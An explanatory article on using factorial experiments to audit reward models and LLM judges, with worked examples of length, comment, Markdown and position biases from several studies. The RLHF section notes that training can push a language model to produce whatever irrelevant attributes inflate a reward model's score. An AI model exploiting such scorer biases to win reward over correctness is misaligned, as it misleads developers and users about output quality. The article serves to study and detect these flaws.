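# Factorial and conjoint experiments for auditing reward models and LLM judges

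## Reward models, LLM judges and the parts of a factorial experiment

Reward models and LLM judges are machine-learning systems that replace people in scoring or comparing text, usually a chatbot's responses to user prompts. A reward model is a network trained specifically for this task on a large set of comparisons. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) given written instructions to act as the evaluator. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls both "preference models", a useful term when the difference between them doesn't matter. Developers use preference models because they are cheaper than human readers and can handle far more text. However, neither the training data nor the instructions determine what the score depends on. It may depend on correctness, or on a neat layout that happened to accompany correctness in the training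 data, and it is impossible to tell which from a single score.

In a factorial experiment, the experimenter prepares versions of a text that vary several attributes in every combination, then measures how the score changes from version to version. Agricultural researchers developed the method about a century ago. Marketing researchers developed a related method, conjoint analysis, to study products with many attributes at once.

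### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry rule

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is usually a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a small output layer on top that produces a single value, taken at the end of the response.

The training data consist of comparisons. For each prompt, a person or, increasingly, another AI system has looked at two responses and marked one as better. Comparisons are popular because people and AI systems often find a relative judgement easier to give than a well-calibrated score, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating these labels as ground truth, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

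Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score $s_A$ and response B has the score $s_B$, the probability that A wins the comparison is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.2, the gap is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, the rule predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so each further point raises A's predicted win rate by less than the one before.

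Training starts from people's choices and adjusts the network so that the rule gives the chosen responses a high probability of winning. It does this by reducing a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

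The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Scores also aren't directly comparable across models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, converted scores to ranks before comparing how different models treat the same responses, because the score ranges differed so much. An auditor has the same problem when comparing an attribute's effect in raw points across models. If a model follows the Bradley–Terry rule, an attribute that adds 0.4 points raises a response's chance of winning an even comparison from 50% to about 60%, and that probability is easier to compare across models than the raw points.

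### Training, selection and evaluation

Preference models are used at several stages of a chatbot's life. In training, a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the only human feedback is the comparisons used to train the reward model. If an irrelevant attribute raises the score, the algorithm can train the language model to produce more of it.

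In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n responses to one prompt, the preference model scores each of them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model. Developers also use the same method earlier, to build training sets from the best-scoring responses.

In evaluation, a preference model compares the outputs of two language models over many prompts, and the share of wins becomes the headline result. A company can use one preference model for several of these purposes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot system in which a reward model that scores single responses guides the reinforcement learning. The developers also use that model to calculate win rates, alongside a second model that takes two responses together as input.

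### Scoring one response or comparing two

An LLM judge can score one response at a time (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise), depending on the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a sample prompt for each. The pointwise prompt tells the model to act as an expert evaluator and rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the number. The pairwise prompt shows two responses, A and B, and asks which is better. Pointwise scoring suits tasks that need an absolute score, such as grading a student's solution against a rubric, the task in *RealMath-Eval* (2026).

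The same judge can give quite different results in the two formats. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. When Landesberg showed the judge both responses together and asked for the better one, still allowing ties, ties fell to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference labels favoured one response. When asked to compare the responses in these pairs directly, the judge chose one in 97.9% of cases and reached 78.5% accuracy against the labels, so its new decisions were mostly not forced guesses.

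A pointwise judge can give the same score to two versions of a text that it can tell apart, so an audit based on those scores would miss a real effect. Malik and colleagues saw similarly coarse scores when they asked language models for ratings from 1 to 10. Comparing two responses introduces a different problem, because the judge may favour whichever response is in a particular position. The usual remedy is to randomise the order, as in *Introspective X Training* (2026), where a judge compares each document with several others and the Bradley–Terry rule then turns the wins and losses into one score per document. Landesberg also points to evidence that side-by-side comparison can amplify some biases. An auditor does best to test a judge in the format in which people use it.

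### Why averages over a dataset mislead

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in a dataset can make a reward model seem to favour length even when length has no effect on its scores. Suppose a reward model gives every response 5 points and subtracts 2 if there are typos. In the dataset, people wrote the short responses in a hurry, so 60% of them have typos, compared with 10% of the long ones. The long responses average 4.8 and the short ones 3.8, but the one-point difference is entirely due to typos.

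More data will not help, since the typos come along with every new batch of short responses. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, make the point by writing down two quantities. Let $R$ be the score and $W$ the attribute, 1 for long and 0 for short. The comparison of averages estimates

$$E[R \mid W = 1] - E[R \mid W = 0]$$

which mixes the effect of length with the effect of everything that goes along with length in that dataset. What the auditor wants is

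$$E[R(\text{long version}) - R(\text{short version})]$$

where the two versions belong to the same response and differ in nothing else. The first quantity describes a dataset and a model together. The second comes much closer to describing the model.

They also produced the failure deliberately, by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The comparison of averages then showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, although a review's first letter should not affect its reward. The penalty grew as they put typos into a larger share of the words.

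In the dataset, the writers decided which responses were long, and whatever made them write at length may also have shaped the rest of the text. In an experiment, the auditor controls length by creating a long and a short version of each response. Both versions contain the same typos, so the effect of the typos cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of this kind because a plain correlation can mix the effects of several features. Clean pairs are hard to produce, since a rewrite tends to change more than the auditor asked for.

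On real reward models, Reber and colleagues found much larger effects of length when they compared averages than when they used their own rewriting method. They suspect that much of the "length bias" in the literature comes from how people measured it. Some of the bias is probably real, though, since Bharadwaj and colleagues still found a 60.1% preference for the wordier version when they used controlled pairs.

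### Factors, levels and cells

Length is rarely the only attribute of interest, and a factorial experiment can test several at once. A factor is an attribute that the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it takes. A base item is the prompt or content from which the experimenter makes the versions. A cell is one combination of levels, and a full factorial design has a version of every base item in every cell.

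A hypothetical audit varies two factors, length (short or long) and layout (paragraph or bullet list). One base item consists of a question about getting a coffee stain out of a wool jumper and the facts any answer must contain. From those facts, the auditor writes a short paragraph, a long paragraph, a short list and a long list. With 50 such questions, there are 200 texts to score. In this example, the short paragraphs average 4.0 points, the long paragraphs 5.0, the short lists 4.5 and the long lists 6.5.

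The main effect of a factor is the change in score when that factor changes, averaged over the levels of the other factor. Going from short to long adds 1.0 point in paragraphs and 2.0 points in lists, so the main effect of length is 1.5. Going from paragraph to list adds 0.5 points to short answers and 1.5 to long ones, so the main effect of layout is 1.0. Length raises the score more in lists than in paragraphs, which is an interaction between the two factors.

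The auditor uses all 200 texts to compare 100 long texts with 100 short ones, and uses the same 200 to compare 100 lists with 100 paragraphs. Changing one attribute at a time would take 300 texts to make comparisons of the same size (100 short paragraphs, 100 long paragraphs and 100 short lists), and would not include any long lists. However, the number of cells in a full design multiplies with each added factor. Six factors with two levels each require 64 versions of every base item.

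Base items matter because all four versions of an item answer the same question, so whatever the question adds to the score drops out of the comparison. In a benchmark of 5,000 prompts, Landesberg found that 74% of the variation in the judge's scores lay between prompts and only 26% between responses to the same prompt. An auditor who compared long answers to some questions with short answers to others would have to detect a small effect amid the large variation between prompts.

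The factorial design comes from Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Researchers there had already laid out field trials in this way in the nineteenth century, but the theory came after 1919, when the station's director, John Russell, hired the young mathematician Ronald Fisher. In a 1926 article on field experiments, Russell advised that "only one question should be asked at a time". Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, took the opposite view and recommended what he called complex experiments, with several questions in one trial. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, remarks that Fisher could not then have named a single experiment successfully carried out on these principles. Fisher's colleague Frank Yates wrote the practical manual, *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937). It defines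 factorial experiments as those that include all combinations of several sets of treatments, and was written for researchers who liked the idea but had trouble with the layout and the arithmetic. Fisher's methods spread to industry, and later to psychology and education.

### A model as an experimental subject

Psychology experiments test people, and much of their design deals with the problems this creates. Someone who rates four answers about the same coffee stain will probably guess the purpose of the study by the second or third. Earlier ratings also affect later ones, and attention fades. Researchers therefore often show each person only a few of the cells, in shuffled order.

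Little of this is necessary when auditing a preference model. The model does not tire, and it has no memory between calls, so earlier versions of an answer don't affect its judgement of later ones unless the auditor includes them in the prompt. In the pairwise format, however, both versions are in the same prompt, so the judgement of each can depend on the other.

An auditor can also have a model score far more replies than a human subject would. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and there were about 128,000 of them for the Llama 3 models and 256,000 for the Gemma models. By comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements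 on each of 100 pairs per attribute.

A person who rates the same answer twice may well give two different ratings, but a reward model with fixed weights returns the same number for the same text, apart from tiny numerical differences. An LLM judge's output is normally partly random, but the auditor can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Landesberg set it to 0 and used a dated snapshot of GPT-5, which guards against the provider changing the model during the experiment. When the score repeats exactly, scoring the same text again adds no information, so the money is better spent on new base items.

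Results from one reward model are harder to generalize than results from a group of people. A hundred people are a sample from a population, so we can use their average to learn about people who took no part, whereas one reward model is a sample of one. Christian and colleagues found that the ten models ranked the same one-word replies very differently, even when they came from the same developer, so we can't assume that an effect measured on one model holds for another.

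## Why attributes must be varied independently of quality

A writer who knows a subject well often says more about it and organises it better, so a preference model that responded only to quality would still give longer, better organised answers higher scores. To find out whether the model also responds directly to stylistic attributes such as length and organisation, an auditor has to vary them independently of quality.

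Two factors are orthogonal if knowing the level of one gives no information about the level of the other. The University of Southampton's definition says that two categorical factors are orthogonal when each level of one is measured at every level of the other. Suppose an audit has 50 texts in each of four cells: accurate and terse, accurate and elaborated, inaccurate and terse, inaccurate and elaborated. Half of the texts in each style are accurate, so a judge that scores only accuracy will give the two styles about the same average score. If 80 of the 100 elaborated texts but only 20 of the 100 terse ones were accurate, the same judge would appear to favor elaboration. The course notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* add that the estimates of separate effects do not covary when treatments are orthogonal, so an error in the estimated effect of accuracy doesn't carry over into the estimated effect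 of style.

EmoPrefer, a benchmark for judging descriptions of emotions in video clips, does not vary style independently of quality. A judge receives a clip and two descriptions, and has to predict which one a human annotator preferred. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that every pair in the larger version of the dataset came from two different AI systems, and that a simple word-frequency classifier could identify the system from the text 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A logistic regression given only the lengths of the descriptions and which systems had written them scored 65.8, where random guessing gives about 50. A fine-tuned judge with access to the video frames and audio scored 66.8.

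A judge could therefore reach that score by checking the descriptions against the clip or by recognising the writer. The trained judges' errors suggest that they recognised the writer. When the annotator preferred the description from the system with the worse record, these judges still chose the one from the system with the better record 63–80% of the time. Yang and colleagues also trained a text judge with a penalty for any correlation between its score and either length or the system's record, and its result fell to 50.5. They warn that the penalty may also have removed real differences in quality, because the systems that write better descriptions also have recognisable styles.

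### A model with quality, style and position

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone are not enough to separate the effect of style from the effect of quality when every answer has one fixed style. The proof uses the model that someone attempting this separation would normally fit, the Bradley–Terry rule with two extra terms.

Answer $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and a style $x_i$, which is 0 if the answer is terse and 1 if it is elaborated. When answer $a$ comes first and answer $b$ second, the probability that the judge prefers $a$ is

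$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same logistic function as before. The coefficient $c$ is the number of points that elaboration adds, and $\kappa$ is the bonus for coming first (negative if the judge favours the second answer). If both answers have the same style, the term with $c$ disappears. A developer who wants "debiased" scores fits all of these numbers at once and then ranks the answers by $\theta$ alone.

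### Why comparisons cannot recover the style coefficient

Choose any number $\delta$. Add it to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract it from the style coefficient, so that $\theta'_i = \theta_i + \delta x_i$ and $c' = c - \delta$. Inside the logistic function, the position term stays as it was and the other terms change as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{change in the quality gap:} \quad & (\theta'_a - \theta'_b) - (\theta_a - \theta_b) = \delta\,(x_a - x_b) \\
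\text{change in the style term:} \quad & (c' - c)(x_a - x_b) = -\delta\,(x_a - x_b) \\
\text{total change:} \quad & 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Every comparison keeps the same probability, so $c$ is not identified, meaning that no set of verdicts, however large, can distinguish one value of $c$ from another. The comparisons determine only the sum $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, up to a constant. Xu and colleagues call this sum apparent quality.

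Suppose a terse answer has an apparent quality of 1.0 and an elaborated one has 1.5. These may be their true qualities, if the judge has no style preference. But the elaborated answer's true quality may instead be 0.5, with the judge adding 1.0 for elaboration. Ignoring position effects, the elaborated answer would win about 62% of the time in either case, although it is the better answer only in the first.

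Adding more answers does not help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the auditor adds another elaborated answer with an apparent quality of 2.0. Its quality is 2.0 on the first account and 1.0 on the second, and on both accounts this is 0.5 higher than the quality of the other elaborated answer. Each new answer adds an unknown quality, which can always be adjusted to fit whatever we assume about style.

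Xu and colleagues confirmed this by counting unknowns. A pool of 30 answers has 32 (30 qualities, $c$ and $\kappa$), but the comparisons determine only 30 independent combinations of them. One of the two missing combinations is harmless, since adding the same constant to every quality doesn't affect the comparisons. The other is missing because changes in $\theta$ can offset a change in $c$.

### Writing the same content in two styles

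The proof depends on each answer having its own quality and a single style. A paired rendering design removes that condition. The auditor writes each content in both styles, and the analysis gives the two versions one shared quality. When the judge compares them, with the elaborated version first, the quality cancels:

$$P(\text{elaborated beats terse}) = \sigma(c + \kappa)$$

In the example, the auditor would write an elaborated version of the terse answer and show the judge both. If the judge has no style preference, each version should win half the time after controlling for position. If the judge adds 1.0 for elaboration, the elaborated version should win 73% of the time. Raising the elaborated version's quality can no longer offset a change in $c$, because it would raise the terse version's quality equally.

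Comparing answers with different content is still useful because it can show how strong a preference is. In a separate check, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in 100% of pairs with equal content. This result shows the direction of the preference but puts no upper limit on its size. If the elaborated version of a poor answer sometimes loses to the terse version of a good one, the auditor can estimate roughly how large a difference in quality outweighs the preference for elaboration.

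The main paired experiment used answers about the Moon, each made from six statements drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. The quality of each set of six was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each set had two versions. The terse version listed the statements, and the elaborated version added an authoritative-sounding clause to each statement without adding any facts. Fifteen sets gave a pool of 30 texts, and the judge compared every text with every other in both orders, for 870 verdicts per pool. Four open-weight judges were each run on six pools, for a total of 24 pools and 20,880 verdicts.

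Xu and colleagues then analysed the same verdicts in two ways. When they gave each of the 30 texts its own quality, the comparisons determined 30 of 32 unknowns and left $c$ undetermined. When they gave the two versions of each content the same quality, the comparisons determined 16 of 17 unknowns, all except the harmless constant. The whole gain therefore came from treating the two versions as equally good.

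That is also an assumption, but a reader can check it by confirming that both versions contain the same six statements. If the extra clauses made an answer clearer, the estimate of $c$ would include the judge's response to the added clarity.

### How much information the pairing adds

Xu and colleagues used a profile likelihood to measure how well the verdicts determine $c$. They fixed $c$ at each of nine values, from one point below the best estimate to one point above it. For each value, they found the qualities and position term that made the observed verdicts most probable, and recorded the logarithm of that probability. If the curve through the nine results has a clear peak, values of $c$ near the peak fit the verdicts best. If the curve is flat, every value of $c$ fits them equally well.

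The height difference between the best and worst values is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A difference of 1 nat means the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under the best value as under the worst, and each further nat multiplies that ratio by about 2.7.

They also collected 108,120 more verdicts using pools of 8, 25 and 40 contents. Without pairing, the difference was 0.0000 nats at every size, even though the number of comparisons per pool grew from 240 to 6,320. With pairing, it rose from 10.8 to 172.7 nats. Even 10.8 nats makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable under the best value as under the worst. This ratio probably overstates the certainty, because it treats every verdict as separate evidence when the same texts recur in many comparisons. The zero difference isn't affected, because it follows from the algebra.

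A difference of 172.7 nats means that the verdicts locate $c$ precisely, not that the judge has a strong style preference. A judge with no style preference could produce a sharp peak at $c = 0$.

### An old result in other fields

Xu and colleagues claim "no theorem that would surprise a psychometrician" and trace the problem to older work on measurement and on panel data, in which researchers observe the same people or firms repeatedly. An economist who gives every worker a separate baseline wage can estimate the effect of joining a trade union, because some workers join or leave during the study, but cannot estimate the effect of birthplace, because it never changes and the baseline absorbs it. Style is like birthplace in the unpaired analysis, because each content appears in only one style and its baseline absorbs the effect of that style. The paired design presents the same content in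 both styles, so psychologists would recognise it as a repeated-measures experiment.

Xu and colleagues add the application to LLM judges. Developers fit the style coefficient and report it as though they had measured it, but the comparisons contain no information about it.

### Why swapping the order is enough for position

Position preference is much easier to measure because position is a property of the comparison. The auditor can put an answer first in one call and second in the next without rewriting it.

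Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, set out the algebra using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Write $g$ for the gap in apparent quality between answers $a$ and $b$. The log-odds that $a$ wins are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{with } a \text{ first:} \quad & g + \kappa \\
\text{with } a \text{ second:} \quad & g - \kappa
\end{aligned}
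$$

$g$ is half the sum of the two log-odds, and $\kappa$ is half their difference. Suppose $a$ wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so $g$ and $\kappa$ are both about 0.69. With this $\kappa$, the judge would choose the first of two equally good answers 67% of the time. An auditor who ran only the order with $a$ first would see 80% and could not tell how much of it was due to position. A judge usually returns a verdict without a probability, so the auditor has to accumulate evidence over many swapped pairs, as Zhang and colleagues note.

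Swapping the order of the answers does not reduce the style problem, since $g$ still contains both quality and style. In one test, Xu and colleagues tried to find the five best answers in pools of 30, using five judges that favoured elaboration. By counting wins, they found 61% of the best answers on average. They also found 61% when they asked the judges in both orders and took a majority vote, a standard remedy for position bias.

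The auditor should record which answer came first, not just average the two orders. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging removes the first answer's advantage but makes the judge look less sensitive to differences between answers. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, averaging shrinks its apparent sensitivity to small quality gaps to about 36% of the true value. Style preferences shrink in the same way. A preference worth 0.4 points should give the elaborated version about 60% of wins, but with this judge the average over both orders would be about 54%. Including the position effect $\kappa$ in the model avoids this shrinkage.

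Some real judges have even stronger position preferences. In data that Liu and colleagues reanalysed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. Such a judge's verdicts can reveal almost nothing about style or quality, however they are analysed.

### What a prior does when there is no design

Software that fits the unpaired model usually still returns a definite value for $c$. It can do so because the developer has supplied a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, the prior treats qualities and style coefficients near zero as more plausible than large ones. Among all the combinations that explain the verdicts equally well, the software returns the one that best fits the prior. Writing $\phi$ for apparent quality, the estimate is

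$$\hat{c} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/(\lambda N \tau^2)}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior pulls qualities towards zero, and $\tau$ is the prior's standard deviation for $c$.

For the earlier answers with apparent qualities of 1.0 and 1.5, setting $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to about 3.2, the value Xu and colleagues used, gives an estimate of 0.42 for $c$, so the elaborated answer is better by only 0.08. With $\tau$ at 0.32, the estimate is 0.02 and the elaborated answer is better by 0.48. Narrowing the prior changes the explanation for most of the gap from style to quality, even though the verdicts are the same.

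As $\tau$ grows, the estimate approaches the average apparent quality of the elaborated answers minus that of the terse ones. This difference measures style preference only if the two groups are equally good. An experimenter can make that true on average by assigning styles at random. Xu and colleagues did something close to this in their main benchmark by shuffling the styles and rejecting any shuffle whose correlation with quality reached 0.12 in either direction. In that benchmark, the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers found, for the five judges that favoured elaboration.

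In natural data, style is not randomly assigned, so it can be correlated with quality. In simulations, correcting for style helped less as this correlation increased, and began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings. On existing datasets, the correction helped with LLMBar but hurt with SummEval and Nectar. Checking whether it helps on a particular task requires information beyond the comparisons themselves, such as a small set of trusted labels.

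The same problem arises when judges and candidates come from the same model families. Liu and colleagues give an example with two families, each supplying one candidate and one judge, where both judges split their votes evenly. The candidates may be equally good and the judges impartial. Or the first candidate may be better by a full point, while the judge from its own family marks it down by a point and the other judge favours its own family's candidate by a point. More votes from these judges could not distinguish these two cases. A judge from a third family could, because it shares a family with neither candidate. It should split its votes evenly in the first case and choose the better candidate 73% of the time in the second.

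Some adjustments avoid the flat likelihood by giving one quality score to each language model instead of each answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. These are human votes, but the statistical problem is the same. Each model wrote many answers with different amounts of bold text, so its single quality score could not absorb the effect of bold, and the regression gave a definite estimate. But that estimate can be read as a pure style preference only if a model's answers with more bold are no better than its answers with less. Zilinskas and colleagues do not assume this, and point out that formatting also varies with the difficulty of the prompt and the correctness of the answer.

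Style attributes were also correlated with one another. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning in a model with bold alone, 19.0% in a model that added the other four formatting features, and 11.0% in a model that also added measures of length and language and used slightly fewer votes. For lists, the estimate fell from 16.8% to 6.6% and then to 1.7%.

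The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten ranks. There was no sign that adjusting made the ranking a better measure of ability. After adjustment for formatting alone, its correlation with each of the seven capability benchmarks fell slightly, although every confidence interval for the change included zero. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating a preference for presentation from a response to quality requires an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

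## Main effects and interactions in crossed designs

Code suits an experiment that varies presentation and keeps content fixed, because comments change how a program looks but not what it does. Running the program also shows whether it works, so nobody has to judge its correctness. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) used 353 short Python problems to test a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Each problem had four solutions: correct and terse, correct and commented, buggy and terse, and buggy and commented.

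This is a full factorial design, also called a crossed design. It shows how much comments and correctness each matter on average, and whether the effect of comments depends on correctness.

### The difference of differences

One of the problems asks for the cubes of the numbers in a list. The correct solution raises each number to the third power and the buggy one raises it to the fourth. The reward model gave the four versions these scores:

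| | Terse | Commented | Effect of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.984 | −0.893 | +0.091 |
| Buggy | −1.131 | −0.955 | +0.176 |
| Effect of correctness | +0.147 | +0.062 | |

Comments raised the score of both programs, but they raised the buggy one's score almost twice as much. An interaction is the difference between two such effects:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{interaction} &= \text{effect of comments on correct code} - \text{effect of comments on buggy code} \\
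&= 0.091 - 0.176 = -0.085
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the effect of correctness in uncommented code from its effect in commented code gives the same number (0.062 − 0.147 = −0.085), because both calculations add and subtract the same four scores. "Comments help buggy code more" and "correctness counts for less in commented code" describe the same result, and the scores support both equally. If the interaction were zero, comments would add the same amount to both programs' scores. Some statistics textbooks divide the interaction by two, so published figures are directly comparable only when they use the same definition.

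On this problem, the reward model scored the commented buggy solution 0.029 points higher than the terse correct one, so choosing by score would have selected the wrong program.

### The averages over 353 problems

Weon and Kang took the correct solutions from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises. They made each buggy version with one small change, such as swapping a plus for a minus or increasing a small integer by one, and kept it only if it failed the problem's unit tests. They dropped 145 problems where no such change broke the solution. The commented versions had a description at the top of the function, comments between the lines and a closing comment. Weon and Kang also ran these versions to confirm that the comments had not changed the results.

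In the first attempt, the tool that inserted the bugs also tidied the code's layout, while the correct solutions kept their original layout, so the layout partly revealed which programs were buggy. Putting all four versions through the same tool fixed this.

The average effects, with their 95% confidence intervals, were as follows:

| Change | Average effect on the score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
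| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | 0.011 to 0.157 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | 0.078 to 0.228 |
| Correct instead of buggy, terse | +0.158 | 0.128 to 0.187 |
| Correct instead of buggy, commented | +0.087 | 0.069 to 0.106 |

Each main effect is the average of two rows, and the interaction is the difference between them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{main effect of comments} &= (0.083 + 0.154)/2 = 0.1185 \\
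\text{main effect of correctness} &= (0.158 + 0.087)/2 = 0.1225 \\
\text{interaction} &= 0.083 - 0.154 = 0.087 - 0.158 = -0.071
\end{aligned}
$$

On average, adding comments raised this reward model's score almost as much as making the code correct. Comments also reduced the score gap between correct and incorrect code by 45%.

The two intervals for correctness do not overlap, which is good evidence of a real interaction. The two intervals for comments overlap, even though the difference between those effects is the same −0.071. The width of the comment intervals implies that the effect of comments varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, far more than the average effect. Much of this variation must have been common to the correct and buggy versions of the same problem, so it cancels in the interaction. An auditor should therefore calculate the interaction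 within each problem and find the interval for the average, because checking whether two intervals overlap can miss a real interaction.

When terse correct code was compared with commented buggy code, the correct program scored higher on only 50.7% of problems because the average scores were nearly equal. Correctness added 0.158 points to terse code and comments added 0.154 to buggy code, leaving a gap of 0.004. This gap always equals the main effect of correctness minus the main effect of comments (0.1225 − 0.1185), whatever the size of the interaction. When the correct program had the comments, the two main effects added up to 0.241 points, but it still scored higher on only 61.5% of problems because the effect of comments varied so much.

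These numbers are specific to one reward model, one set of problems and one style of commenting. A single bare comment line lowered the score, and a larger model from the same family penalised the comments that the smaller one rewarded. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the smaller model added 1.24 points for comments and only 0.04 for correctness, and it preferred commented buggy code to terse correct code 98.6% of the time.

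### What testing one factor at a time would miss

Suppose an auditor started from the terse correct solutions and changed one thing at a time. Adding comments would raise the score by 0.083 and inserting a bug would lower it by 0.158, so the auditor would conclude that correctness matters almost twice as much as comments. The auditor would also predict, by summing the two effects, that commented buggy code scores 0.075 below the terse correct solutions. It actually scores only 0.004 below them, and the difference of 0.071 is the interaction.

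An auditor who started from terse, buggy code would instead have found that comments added 0.154 and fixing the bug added 0.158, so the two would have seemed about equally important. Both auditors would have measured correctly, but the effects differ between their baselines.

The same problem occurs in farming and engineering. *Multi-Factor Experiments* gives the example of manure that suits some types of corn better than others. A researcher who tested the manure on only one type would never discover this. The statistician George Box describes a bearing experiment that varied the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation of the outer ring (roughly, how closely its groove fits the rolling parts). Raising both together increased bearing life fivefold. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they missed the improvement because most engineers changed only one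 factor at a time.

If the factors don't interact, the effects found by changing one factor at a time hold at every baseline. But the auditor can't know whether the factors interact without testing the remaining combination.

### Interactions with the kind of text and the judge

The effect of length can depend on what the extra words contain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges on pairs where the longer response contained filler and on pairs where the shorter response was a truncated version of a complete one. On the truncated pairs, all the judges usually preferred the complete response, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. On the filler pairs, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the longer response (by 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference), GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter one at −0.12. A single average length effect for Claude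 would hide both its preference for complete answers and its slight preference against filler.

This example has three factors: length, the kind of extra text, and the judge. It therefore has three two-way interactions, one for each pair of factors, and one three-way interaction, which measures how much a two-way interaction changes with the level of the third factor. Here, padding and useful content had very different effects on Claude's preference and more similar effects on Llama's.

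Analysts often leave interactions out to keep a model simple. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a method for sharing evaluation work among several judges, models each judge as having one average level of leniency and treats all interactions as noise. These interactions may include a judge being lenient on reasoning tasks but strict on creative ones, or penalising wordy answers more than other judges do. Rotating the judges cancels their average leniency exactly but only reduces the effect of interactions, as it would any other noise.

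### RM-Bench as a crossed design

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a larger crossed design that reward-model developers still use in 2026. It has about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote both responses for most prompts. For chat, Liu and colleagues had it insert factual errors into its own answers. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong.

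These original responses were detailed and used Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that to make a concise one. Crossing the three styles of the correct response with the three styles of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| Correct response | Against concise incorrect | Against detailed incorrect | Against detailed Markdown incorrect |
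|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model is right when it gives the correct response the higher score. Easy accuracy averages the three comparisons in which the correct response has the richer style, and hard accuracy averages the three in which the incorrect response does. In the normal comparisons, both responses have the same style. A model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three groups, and random guessing would give 50%.

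Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best overall score in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. Its accuracy on the hard comparisons was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so a richer style usually outweighed correctness there. Another model in their top 20, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, seems to have scored plainer answers higher, since its accuracy was 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones.

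The length gap between styles varies by domain. In chat, correct responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 with Markdown, while in maths they average 319 and 720. Responses in the same style can also differ in length. In chat, detailed incorrect responses average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length could lower even the normal accuracy.
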